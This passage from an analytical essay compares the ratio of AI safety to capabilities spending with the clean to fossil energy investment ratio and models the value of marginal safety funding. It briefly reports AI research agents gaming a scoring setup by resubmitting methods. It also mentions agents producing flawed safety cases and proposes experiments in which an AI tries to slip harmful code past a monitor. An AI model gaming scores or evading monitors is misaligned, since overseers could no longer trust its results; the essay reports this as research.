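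The headline AI ratio would barely reflect such a slowdown. A data centre costs the same whether its chips train new models or serve customers, so switching most research chips to serving customers would leave the four big companies' $730 billion of capital spending almost unchanged. To make the ratio reflect cuts in what drives the problem, one would have to compare safety spending with research budgets instead.

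## The case that the two ratios are not comparable

Better figures for research budgets would make the AI ratio more precise, but on the third view they still wouldn't make it comparable with the energy ratio, because remedial spending has a different role in each. A utility can build a solar farm instead of a coal plant because both produce electricity. A safety team studies, tests or monitors the systems that run in a data centre, so it isn't a substitute for one.

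Clean energy therefore mostly replaces the fossil fuels that cause the harm, while safety work is mostly done alongside capabilities work. The IEA estimates that a decade of investment in renewables, nuclear power, electrification and efficiency saved five importing regions, including China and the European Union, about $260 billion in fossil fuel imports in 2025. Fossil fuel producers lost those sales. Safety grants don't reduce chip makers' sales in this way, and some of the grant money goes to chip makers because safety researchers also need computing power.

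The two ratios also have different end points. As an energy system becomes fully clean, fossil investment falls to zero and the ratio rises without limit. A perfectly safe AI industry would still build data centres, and it might always spend less on safety than on building, as carmakers presumably spend less on brakes than on the rest of the car. In energy, 1 to 1 is a stage in replacing fossil fuels with clean energy, and the world passed it partly because clean energy became profitable. Safety work doesn't replace data centres, so a 1 to 1 ratio in AI would mean about $730 billion of safety work a year on top of $730 billion of capex.

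Hardly anyone thinks AI needs that much safety spending. If every data centre carried the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring system, the cost would be very roughly $146 billion, a ratio of 1 to 5 with other spending. If safety took 25% of the total, as it often does in a nuclear plant, the ratio would be 1 to 3. Both ratios suggest that 1 to 1 is the wrong target, and both are far higher than 1 to 400, though neither establishes how much safety work AI needs.

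### What $730 billion could buy

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, gives an idea of what safety research costs. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), it started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That is about $20 million a year, or $1.3 million per person, though LawZero planned to hire more. At that rate, $730 billion would employ about 550,000 people. Olson's guess that everyone in AI safety might fit on one airliner is probably too low, but even a field ten times that size would have to grow more than 180-fold to reach that number.

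Some groups can grow very fast. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the research group Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four of Manifund's grantmakers. It later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. That is more than 1,100 times the original sum, although it funds a merged organisation. Spending $730 billion a year would still take more than 4,500 grants of that size annually.

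*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page on how much money the field could use, puts the first limit at about $10 billion a year. Below that, it argues, the main constraint is the supply of trained researchers. Above it, the field would run short of capable institutions and clear research directions, and the difficulty of the problem itself would start to limit progress. I don't expect the $10 billion estimate to be right to within a factor of two.

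Even if the true limit were ten times higher, at $100 billion a year, its ratio to $730 billion would be only about 1 to 7. Donors probably couldn't supply more than that, since Ransohoff's upper figure for all causes together is also $100 billion a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from Ransohoff's estimate of philanthropic assets and models how much of the new AI wealth could reach AI safety, allowing for how easily donors can sell their shares, how fast they give and which causes they choose.

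A safety group could spend money much faster on computing power than on hiring, because it could rent more chips. But the chips would be useful only if researchers had enough good experiments to run on them. These limits are a poor argument against giving more now, because philanthropic funding, at $1.85 billion, could grow fivefold before reaching even the lower threshold.

### Investment in safer designs

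If clean energy investment differs from safety spending because clean energy replaces fossil fuels, its counterpart in AI is investment in systems that do the same work with less danger. LawZero comes closest. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its co-president, Sam Ramadori, said Bengio thought he could invent a model with a different core from today's language models, one that would avoid their unpredictable and sometimes dangerous behaviour. LawZero calls the system Scientist AI and hopes to sell products based on it. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, the system will have no memory or goals.

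Scientist AI is also partly meant to supplement AI agents rather than replace them. It is supposed to estimate the probability that an agent's action would cause harm, and to block the action if the probability is too high. A company that used it this way would still be running the agent. To replace the agent, Scientist AI would have to do the same jobs about as well, which may be hard for a system without goals. However, LawZero intends it to be "highly capable", and Nvidia has donated computing power to help train it.

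In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) in funding from Canada and Germany. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Even if LawZero spent all of it in one year, the ratio of that spending to the four big companies' capex would be about 1 to 3,400.

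Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company that Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, is much harder to classify. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it has raised $7 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI is worth $32 billion, has no product or revenue, and expects an investment from Nvidia to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. Its spending could count as safety spending if the company is designing a safe system, as its name suggests, but anyone who thinks superintelligence is the danger would see a company racing to build it and count the same money as capabilities spending.

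Counting SSI's $7 billion as investment in safer AI would change the ratio from 1 to 3,400 to about 1 to 100. Anthropic could make a similar claim to be the careful alternative, and counting its computing bill of roughly $30 billion as safer rather than ordinary investment as well would give about 1 to 19. Energy analysts also argue about borderline cases, but they can measure how much carbon dioxide a power plant emits per unit of electricity. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI design is, so a ratio of safer to ordinary AI investment mostly depends on which companies the person calculating it trusts.

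### Carbon capture as the counterpart of safety work

The alternative is to keep AI safety in the comparison and look for its counterpart in energy. Carbon capture is a good candidate. A coal plant with capture equipment sells the same electricity but costs more to run. Likewise, an AI system with a monitor gives the customer much the same answer at a higher computing cost.

The IEA's *Financing CCUS at Scale* (2026) puts investment in carbon capture at just over $5 billion in 2025. Fossil fuel investment was about $1.2 trillion, so the ratio was 1 to 240. The AI ratio is 1 to 395 on the headline count, so using carbon capture instead of all clean investment reduces the gap between the two causes from a factor of 700 to 1.6. With the broad estimate of safety spending, the AI ratio is 1 to 180, and carbon capture is more neglected than AI safety by this measure.

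The reasons for the low spending are similar too. The IEA says that carbon capture, unlike other clean technologies, handles "a product with little intrinsic market value", carbon dioxide. Companies therefore need a subsidy, a carbon price or a legal requirement before they will pay for it. In energy, as in AI, a field can't always use the money on offer. Governments have earmarked more than $50 billion for carbon capture over three years, yet around 90% of the projects announced for 2035 still have no final investment decision. In a recent Danish auction, 80% of industrial bidders withdrew because they couldn't manage the risk of depending on other companies for transport and storage.

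Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* treats political will as the main bottleneck for both causes. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who now believes that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove most of the risk from misaligned AI. If he is right, much of the remaining work is to put those measures in place, and a law requiring them might achieve more than a larger research budget.

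The pairing is imperfect because some carbon capture money goes to bioethanol plants and industrial sites, which aren't part of the $1.2 trillion. It also leaves out efforts to cut methane leaks and gas flaring, which the IEA tracks and which are additions to fossil fuel production in the same sense. Including them would raise the ratio. The ratio could also change quickly. In 2025, the IEA calculated that carbon capture investment would rise more than tenfold by 2027 if every approved project went ahead. A tenfold rise from $5 billion would bring the ratio to 1 to 24.

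A more serious objection is that carbon capture is a minor part of the plan for climate change. Li and Wright (2026), in *2026 CCUS*, put operating capacity at 73 million tonnes a year, about 0.2% of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use. Hauber (2026), in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage (CCUS)*, reports that carbon capture contributes less than 5% of the emissions cuts by 2050 in the IEA's net-zero scenario, while renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency contribute more than 82%. A shortage of carbon capture therefore matters less, because people can cut emissions in other ways, such as by building solar farms.

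AI has no proven substitute comparable to the solar farm, so reducing its risks depends almost entirely on safety measures added to AI systems. Two ratios of about 1 to 240 and 1 to 400 can therefore reflect very different situations. The lack of a good substitute is a reason to worry more about AI, but neither ratio measures it.

### Money that serves both purposes

Fossil fuel investment does little to make solar panels better. In AI, capabilities spending can directly improve the tools that safety researchers use.

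In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and tried again.

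The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model resisted 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on several tests, so an agent that made no gain on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

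The leading methods beat the original model for all ten behaviours on tests that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

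Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and that of a human researcher at $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips they used for training, while one researcher's eight-hour day would cost $1,200.

Capabilities spending paid for Claude Opus 4.8, and no part of it should be counted as safety spending, because Anthropic would have built the model even if safety researchers had not used it. The model lets a safety researcher do more with a given budget, which is a gain in tractability. A safety budget of $1.85 billion may now buy much more research than it would have two years ago, but spending ratios don't measure that difference.

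How much more depends on the kind of research. All ten behaviours had tests that could score an agent's work automatically. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research also includes vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with serious errors that neither they nor the humans notice. The developers would then release a dangerous model with more confidence than if they had done no research. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score by chance.

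Safety work can help capabilities in return. Two of the ten behaviours were making claims that a source doesn't support and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Both are safety problems, but they also put customers off, so companies have commercial reasons to fix them. LawZero even called safety "itself a core capability" when it announced its new funding. To the extent that this is true, companies will pay for safety without help from donors. Donors are most needed for safety work that doesn't make a product easier to sell.

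One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum took the overlap to an extreme by suggesting that all of Alphabet's 2022 operating expenses, $203 billion, could count as AI safety spending because the company presumably doesn't want to end the world. When another commenter objected that Google DeepMind's technical safety team was tiny, the first replied that ordinary programmers also spend their careers trying to make code do what they want.

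The reply fails as a whole, though it is right that a count based on job titles will miss engineers whose work makes AI more reliable. Wanting to avoid a disaster is different from paying to prevent it, and oil executives presumably don't want the climate to collapse either. Counting everything a company spends as safety would also put the same dollars on both sides of the ratio, which would then be close to 1 to 1 whatever the company did.

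A better test is whether the spending would continue if people stopped believing in the danger. Most of Alphabet's budget would stay the same, while grants for research on loss of control would largely disappear. Applied fairly, this test would also exclude from the climate total the clean energy investment that countries make for energy security. Someone who rejects the Alphabet argument but counts all $2.2 trillion as climate spending holds AI to a stricter standard than energy.

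### Whether the order of magnitude survives

A defender of the headline comparison could accept all these objections and reply that they matter little because the gap is 700-fold. Even if the definitions distorted that gap by a factor of ten, AI safety would still look far more neglected. To test this argument, the table compares like with like as far as possible.

| Pairing | Energy ratio | AI ratio | How many times lower the AI ratio is |
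|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: clean energy and AI safety | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 395 | 700 |
| Substitutes: clean energy and safer AI, LawZero only | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 3,400 | 6,100 |
| Substitutes: clean energy and safer AI, LawZero and SSI | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 180 |
| Additions: carbon capture and AI safety, cautious count | 1 to 240 | 1 to 600 | 2.5 |
| Additions: carbon capture and AI safety, broad count | 1 to 240 | 1 to 180 | 0.75 |

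The reply works for each cause taken separately. For example, companies spend far more on building AI than anyone spends on making it safe, and no reasonable definition reverses that. But the reply fails when the causes are compared, because the result ranges from 0.75 to 6,100. A tenfold error wouldn't matter much, but the choice between substitutes and additions can change the result by a factor of several thousand.

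The defender could still argue that substitutes are the right comparison, because a donor cares about every route to a solution and climate change has a well-funded one. That position is reasonable, and the gap remains large on either count of safer AI. But it depends on a judgement about which remedies work, which a donor would have to make before choosing a row of the table.

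## What a lopsided ratio implies for the value of the next dollar

Even after deciding which remedies to count, a donor needs to know whether heavy spending on fossil fuels or AI capabilities makes her next dollar for the remedy worth more or less. That depends on how the two budgets combine to produce an outcome, and both the direction and size of the effect vary among reasonable formulas.

S is remedial spending and K is driver spending, both in billions of dollars a year. Rounded slightly, S is 2,200 and K is 1,200 for energy, while S is 2 and K is 740 for AI. Unless stated otherwise, we assume the two problems differ only in spending. The results below show how the formulas behave and are not estimates of what a dollar would achieve.

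### Logarithmic returns and the bare ratio

With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/S and does not depend on K. By this measure, the next dollar is worth 2,200 ÷ 2, or 1,100, times as much in AI as in energy.

The bare ratio, K/S, is 370 for AI and about 0.55 for energy, so it is about 680 times higher for AI. If the next dollar of remedial spending is worth K/S, the total good done by that spending grows as K times the logarithm of S. Using the ratio this way therefore assumes logarithmic returns, as before, on a problem whose size is proportional to K.

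So anyone who ranks causes by the bare ratio assumes that a dollar of AI capex does as much harm as a dollar of fossil fuel investment. I know of no evidence for that. The assumption favours energy, which has the larger K, and this is the only reason the score falls from 1,100 to 680. A donor who has already estimated the harm from each problem and then multiplies by K/S counts K twice, as in the river example.

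### A contest between two budgets

Economists use contest functions to describe lawsuits, lobbying, wars and other struggles in which each side's spending reduces the other side's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, survey the main types. The simplest makes a side's chance of success equal to its share of all the money spent:

chance of success = S ÷ (S + K)

The next dollar's value is the slope of this function, K ÷ (S + K)². For AI that is 740 ÷ 742², or about 0.00134 per billion dollars. For energy it is 1,200 ÷ 3,400², or about 0.000104. The value for AI is still higher, but only by a factor of 13.

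Most of AI's advantage disappears because its chance of success, P, is so low. The slope can also be written as P × (1 − P) ÷ S, which is the 1/S from logarithmic returns multiplied by P × (1 − P). That factor is largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even, and shrinks towards zero as either side becomes certain to win. It is 0.23 for energy, where P is 65%, and 0.0027 for AI, where P is 0.27%.

Suppose safety spending stays at $2 billion. If capabilities spending, K, is also $2 billion, another $10 million for safety raises the chance of success by about 0.125 percentage points. The increase falls to about 0.04 points if K is $20 billion, and to about 0.0013 points if K is $740 billion, which is 93 times less than at parity. On this formula, a very lopsided ratio can mean that safety spending is too small relative to capabilities spending for extra money to help much, and that a donor would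 do more good where spending on the two sides is more even.

But the formula treats a dollar spent on safety research as equal to a dollar spent on data centres, and there is no reason to assume they are equal. A good method for detecting deception can work in thousands of data centres. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the function that gives each side's effort its own weight. If each safety dollar counts as much as 370 capabilities dollars, the two sides are even, the next $10 million again adds 0.125 points, and the 93-fold loss disappears. AI's lead over energy rises to about 1,200 if clean energy dollars keep a weight of one.

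I chose a weight of 370 because it balances the two sides, but nobody has measured the true weight. A weight of one is just as much of a guess, and it implies that AI safety has a 0.27% chance of success. That is far more pessimistic than the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which development at full speed leaves a 25% chance of avoiding a loss of control. A 25% chance corresponds to a weight of about 120, and a 75% chance to a weight of about 1,100. AI's lead over energy is about 900 in both cases, but would be about 48 at a 1% chance.

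So in this model, whether safety is outmatched should be judged by the probability of success rather than by the spending ratio. Someone who puts that probability between one in four and three in four gets a value for the next dollar close to the one from logarithmic returns, however lopsided the spending. Driver spending makes the next dollar nearly worthless only for someone who thinks success is almost hopeless.

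The ranking also depends on the form of the contest. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) describes a more general version, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, that raises both budgets to a power m. A higher m gives the bigger spender a greater advantage. With unweighted dollars again, the next dollar is worth about 210 times as much in AI as in energy when m = 0.5, and about 22 times as much in energy as in AI when m = 2. The ranking flips at about m = 1.45.

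When m is above 1, returns increase while the budget is small. At m = 2, they keep increasing until S reaches 58% of K, which for AI would be about $430 billion a year. A dollar added to a small budget would do little by itself, but a very large increase could do a lot. That would be a reason for donors to act together or press governments for money rather than give up.

Hirshleifer also proposes a function that depends on the difference between the budgets, S − K, instead of their ratio. Under this function, a side that spends nothing keeps some chance of success, and the return on each extra dollar rises until the two budgets are equal. He argues that this form suits wars in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired. Using this function requires a number for how strongly each extra billion dollars shifts the odds. AI and energy score almost the same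 if that number is 0.001, but AI scores about 14 times higher if it is 0.01.

In contests whose outcome depends on S/K, the bare ratio K/S is the amount of driver spending a donor would have to prevent to do as much good as one more remedial dollar. That amount is $370 for AI and about 55 cents for energy. If a $1 million campaign led AI companies to cut capex by 0.1%, or $740 million, it would do as much good as $2 million of safety spending. K/S could therefore help a donor choose between funding safety research and campaigning for a slowdown, but not between AI and climate change.

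### A hazard that both budgets change

The other way to include driver spending is to make it a source of danger. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation, given that none has happened yet. In his formula, the hazard rises with the world's total consumption and falls with its total output of safety goods, which range from nuclear treaties to protective equipment in laboratories. Replacing consumption with K and safety goods with S gives a version for a single problem:

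hazard = constant × K^ε ÷ S^β

The exponents ε and β set how strongly each kind of spending affects the hazard. The next remedial dollar reduces the hazard by β × hazard ÷ S. K affects this reduction only through the size of the hazard, which is close to what people who count only remedial spending argue. If the two hazards and the two values of β are equal, AI scores 1,100 times higher, the same as with logarithmic returns. If AI's hazard is ten times as large, AI scores 11,000 times higher.

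With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, doubling K raises the hazard, and therefore the value of the next safety dollar, by 32%. If that value were proportional to the spending ratio, it would double. Doubling both S and K raises the hazard by 7%, even though the ratio stays the same. Aschenbrenner shows that if safety gets a fixed share of a growing economy, the hazard stays constant only when the two exponents are equal. If ε is larger, the hazard keeps rising, so a company could keep a promise to spend a fixed share on safety while its work became steadily more dangerous.

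The hazard formula and the contest function seem to contradict each other. With S fixed at 2, raising K from 2 to 740 makes the next safety dollar about 11 times more valuable under the hazard formula and 93 times less valuable in the unweighted contest. Much of the conflict arises because the hazard formula gives a rate, which can rise without limit, while the contest function gives a probability, which can't exceed 100%.

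Suppose the total risk over some period is 3% when K is 2. Raising K to 740 increases the risk to about 28%, and the next safety dollar then adds eight times as much to the chance of survival as before. If the risk starts at 40%, the same rise in K increases it to 99.6%, and the next dollar adds only one-thirteenth as much as before. The value of reducing the hazard peaks when the risk is about 63%. Beyond that point, safety spending can still greatly reduce the hazard without making survival likely.

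Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a different formula in a paper with the same title, *Existential Risk and Growth*. The hazard depends on the level of technology and on the fraction of potential consumption that society does not give up for safety. Here the first dollar of safety spending has a finite value, whereas in the 2019 formula its value is infinite.

The change matters a great deal when S is tiny. To adapt the formula, let S + K stand for potential consumption and K for what remains after safety spending. With the exponents from the paper's illustration, 1 for technology and 2 for the fraction kept, the hazard is proportional to K² ÷ (S + K). The next remedial dollar then reduces the hazard by hazard ÷ (S + K). At equal hazards, that reduction is only 4.6 times as large in AI as in energy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their simple formula has the unappealing consequence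 that it can be optimal to spend nothing on safety while the hazard is rising. I am therefore reluctant to rely on it for small budgets, but it shows that a factor of 1,100 comes from assuming that the first dollars are extremely valuable.

The table gives AI's score relative to energy and the effect on AI's next safety dollar of doubling capabilities spending.

| Formula | AI's score relative to energy | Effect of doubling K for AI |
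|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 1,100 | None |
| Bare ratio | 680 | Up 100% |
| Contest, equal weights | 13 | Down 50% |
| Contest, AI safety dollars weighted by 370 | 1,200 | Down 11% |
| 2019 hazard formula, equal hazards | 1,100 | Up 32% |

The last row measures value by the fall in the hazard rate, so it doesn't include the limit on probability.

Driver spending might not raise total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can shorten the time a civilisation spends in a dangerous state, and that it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In a later version (2025), they find that risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero. Their argument concerns technology in general. It is weaker for AI spending if the danger comes from each new advance, because going faster then doesn't avoid any of the dangerous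 advances.

### How a lab should pay for more safety work

In the formulas so far, someone can simply add money to either budget. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looks at a single AI lab with limited computing power. The lab divides it among capability research, safety research and customers, so giving more to safety leaves less for the other two.

Gan assumes that the lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, so safety gets about 9% of research computing. He reports that Anthropic estimated its own share at about 6%, using rough labels for a single week in 2026. Even 6% is three times the share assumed for the labs in the broad count of safety spending.

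The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the lab's total computing power doubles every six months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Part of the hazard builds up with every month that a dangerous AI system exists, and the rest comes from each step to a more capable system, however long the step takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts by the same proportion.

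As in the 2019 hazard formula, safety knowledge is worth more when more hazard lies ahead. But extra computing power speeds up safety learning with steeply diminishing returns. When safety research gets 5% of the lab's computing power, half of its learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that halving the hazard takes 2.9 months even if safety research gets all the computing power. At a 5% share it takes about eight months, so 20 times the computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

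A regulator in the model wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe. She can't reduce service to customers beyond a set limit or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. She has to decide whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

Moving computing power from customers to safety gives customers worse service now but leaves the development schedule unchanged. Moving it from capability research slows the lab down, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of capability but also exposes the world to each level for longer. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, and a given amount of computing power moved to safety reduces the hazard by 25% more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers.

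The slowdown hurts customers too, because better models reach them later. They also wait longer for the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends, and this second loss determines where the extra safety computing should come from. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all the lab's computing power once capability research ends, taking the extra safety computing from their share does less harm. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research as well.

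Gan gives two examples with opposite results. If customers could use 95% of the lab's computing power at the end, moving a unit from research to safety lowers his index of services by about 66 points, compared with 39 for a unit taken directly from customers. The 25% advantage in safety doesn't justify the larger loss of services. If customers could use only 45%, taking the unit from research lowers the index by 37 points, so this option reduces services less and improves safety more.

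### From 75% to 51%, and from 25% to 14%

In Gan's main results, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If safety gets a constant share, this allows that share to be 14.8% instead of 5%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

Better timing lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% at the same cost. Safety starts with more than a third of the lab's computing power, and its share falls back to 5% by halfway up the capability scale. Diverting computing power early takes less away from customers because there is less of it and the models it runs are weaker. Safety knowledge gained early also protects at every later stage. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

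Capability research keeps its 50% share throughout, so none of this improvement comes from cutting it. Allowing the regulator to cut research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. This gives some support to judging a safety budget without looking at capabilities spending, though slowing research does become worthwhile in the model when the sacrifices are larger. When customers give up 69% of their services during the period and can't use the freed computing power afterwards, cutting research lowers the risk from 30% to 14.5%.

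The two headline falls also illustrate the limit on probability. In both cases, the plan cuts the total hazard roughly in half. A cut of that size lowers the risk by 24 percentage points when it starts at 75%, 11 points when it starts at 25%, and 21 points when it starts at 90%.

### Which results depend on the calibration

The model's equations imply a threshold that depends on the value of finishing the development period, but the percentages depend on Gan's inputs. He took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and used 25% as a lower case. He then set the productivity of safety research so that an initial 12-month pause would cut 75% to 40%, or 25% to 10%. The 40% also comes from the AI Futures Project, but Gan chose to treat it as the result of a pause. If the pause instead left a 50% risk, the best plan that takes computing power only from customers would reach 58%, and if it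 left 30%, the plan would reach 43%.

If safety research is less productive, increasing its share of computing could be almost useless. Gan kept the underlying dangers the same but made safety research a quarter as productive. The risk at full speed rises to 98%, and nearly tripling safety's share lowers it by only about one point, to 97%. With the original productivity, the same increase lowers the risk by 17 points. The lab's computing shares are identical in the two cases, so safety research can be outmatched for reasons unrelated to the ratio of budgets.

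The 63.5% threshold doesn't change with the starting risk, but it depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers. If extra service doesn't lose value at all, the threshold falls to 36.5%. If it loses value much faster than Gan assumes, the threshold rises above 100%, so capability research should be worthwhile no matter how much customers can use.

The computing power for extra safety work should also come from capability research whenever that research already takes more than about 64% of the lab's total. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that a lab like that should take the computing power from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64%.

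Gan builds the second view of neglectedness into the model by making safety learning depend on safety's share of computing power, not on the amount. If a safety team's computing power stayed the same while the lab's total doubled, the team would learn more slowly. This assumption fits monitoring better than it fits research into new methods. In the main case, the increase in safety's share lowers the risk by 17 points. In a variant where the amount also counts, the same increase lowers it by 24 points, from 59% to 35%.

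None of this shows what a donor's dollar is worth. The model doesn't include prices or climate change. A donor also can't buy a share of a lab's computing power, although she could fund a campaign for a law that requires one.

### Evidence that would separate the formulas

The most useful evidence would show how the value of safety work changes when capabilities spending rises and safety spending stays the same. If returns are logarithmic, the value doesn't change. The bare ratio predicts a proportional rise, the hazard formula predicts a smaller rise until catastrophe becomes likely, and the contest function predicts a fall once the capabilities side is ahead.

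Past spending on AI can't settle this. Jia and colleagues warn that estimating a contest function is difficult because data are poor, causes run in both directions, and rival models may fit equally well. Donors may have tripled their giving in 2026 because AI had become more dangerous, in which case a simple comparison would make safety money look harmful. K may also respond to S, for example if safer products sell better and companies build more of them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger depends partly on market structure and institutions, because these affect how competing firms divide their resources between speed and safety. And a catastrophe that ends the contest can happen only once, so there is no record of repeated wins and losses as there is in sport.

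Researchers could get such a record from smaller contests. A lab could have one AI system try thousands of times to slip harmful code past another that acts as a monitor, and vary how much computing power each side gets. If doubling the monitor's computing power doubles the odds of catching the code, m is about 1; if it quadruples them, m is about 2. The ratio of computing power at which the monitor catches half the attempts would give the weight of a unit of its computing power relative to the attacker's. If the results depended on the gap between the two amounts instead of their ratio, Hirshleifer's difference form would fit better. These tests would measure the weight, which is now a guess, but only for one kind of safety work.

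Energy offers better data than AI because investment varies between countries and from year to year, and researchers can measure each country's emissions. They could test whether an extra billion dollars of clean investment cuts emissions by more or by less where fossil investment is high. They would need to account for prices, policies and imported fuel, but they would have hundreds of observations.

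The hazard formula is harder to test. Aschenbrenner points out that if risk has risen while safety's share of the economy hasn't fallen, ε must be larger than β. He thinks this probably happened over the past century, but he couldn't find good data on safety spending, and the level of risk is a matter of judgement.

For his own model, Gan lists four things someone would need to measure: the computing power used for research; customers' use and any idle capacity; the pace of capability progress; and how much particular pieces of safety work reduce the assessed hazard. Audited accounts could supply the first two. The fourth would be the most useful to a donor. It would also be the hardest to get, because assessors would have to agree on how dangerous a system was before and after the work.

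## Whether the ratio tracks progress on the problem

Nobody can yet measure the hazard from AI, but climate researchers can measure carbon dioxide, so they can check whether the problem has shrunk as the energy ratio has risen. By the most direct measures, it hasn't. BloombergNEF's supply-only ratio rose from an average of about 0.7:1 in 2016–2020 to 1.09:1 in 2025. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that the world's use of coal grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21% in the decade to 2025. Wind and solar grew fivefold, and every major source of energy set a record in 2025.

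Emissions have risen too. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports a record 38.4 billion tonnes of energy-related carbon dioxide in 2025, 5% above 2019. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which counts emissions slightly differently, projects a 0.4% fall to 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and attributes the dip largely to the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz. Emissions from oil are down 1.9%, while those from coal are up 0.6%. The IEA's headline ratio fell from 2:1 in its 2025 edition to 1.8:1 in its 2026 edition, so the projected dip in emissions comes in a year when the ratio, if anything, got worse.

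Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year in 2016–2025, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Energy investment can't account for all of this slowdown, because emissions from land use were about 21% lower than in the previous decade.

On the figures that 80,000 Hours used, projected warming for 2100 fell by about 1.2°C in the decade to 2024. The outlook has therefore improved a good deal, but the yearly damage has not. Whether the ratio tracks progress depends partly on whether progress means lower projected warming or less yearly damage.

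### A yearly flow and a stock of plants

Investment is a yearly flow of money, but emissions come from all the plants, cars and boilers already in use. Suppose a country has 1,000 coal plants and 25 of them close each year. If it builds 30 more and spends twice as much on solar farms, its ratio of clean to fossil investment is 2 to 1, but it ends the year with 1,005 coal plants. If it builds only the solar farms, its ratio is infinite, but it still has 975 coal plants.

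Something like the first case has happened worldwide. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*, from a coalition of energy, industry and finance leaders, shows that clean investment rose from $1.3 trillion in 2020 to $2.1 trillion in 2025. Fossil spending rose from $1.0 trillion to $1.1 trillion, so the ratio improved from 1.3:1 to 1.9:1. Over the same five years, the capacity of coal plants without carbon capture grew from 2,070 to 2,240 gigawatts.

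How much the plants run also matters, but running a coal plant less doesn't change that year's fossil investment. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, the world still has 1,240 gigawatts of this coal capacity in 2035, but uses it about 25% of the time instead of 53%. As a result, its output falls by almost three quarters, while capacity falls by 45%.

Cars are also replaced slowly. The Commission expects electric cars to make up about 27% of sales in 2026, but roughly nine in ten cars on the road still have only a combustion engine. Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the air. Its concentration will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level, and would keep rising for years even if emissions had peaked.

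Fossil investment can be just as slow to take effect. According to the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025), new conventional oil and gas projects have recently taken almost 20 years from exploration licence to first production, with the last six spent on construction. Much of what companies spend on new fields in 2026 will therefore affect supply in the 2030s.

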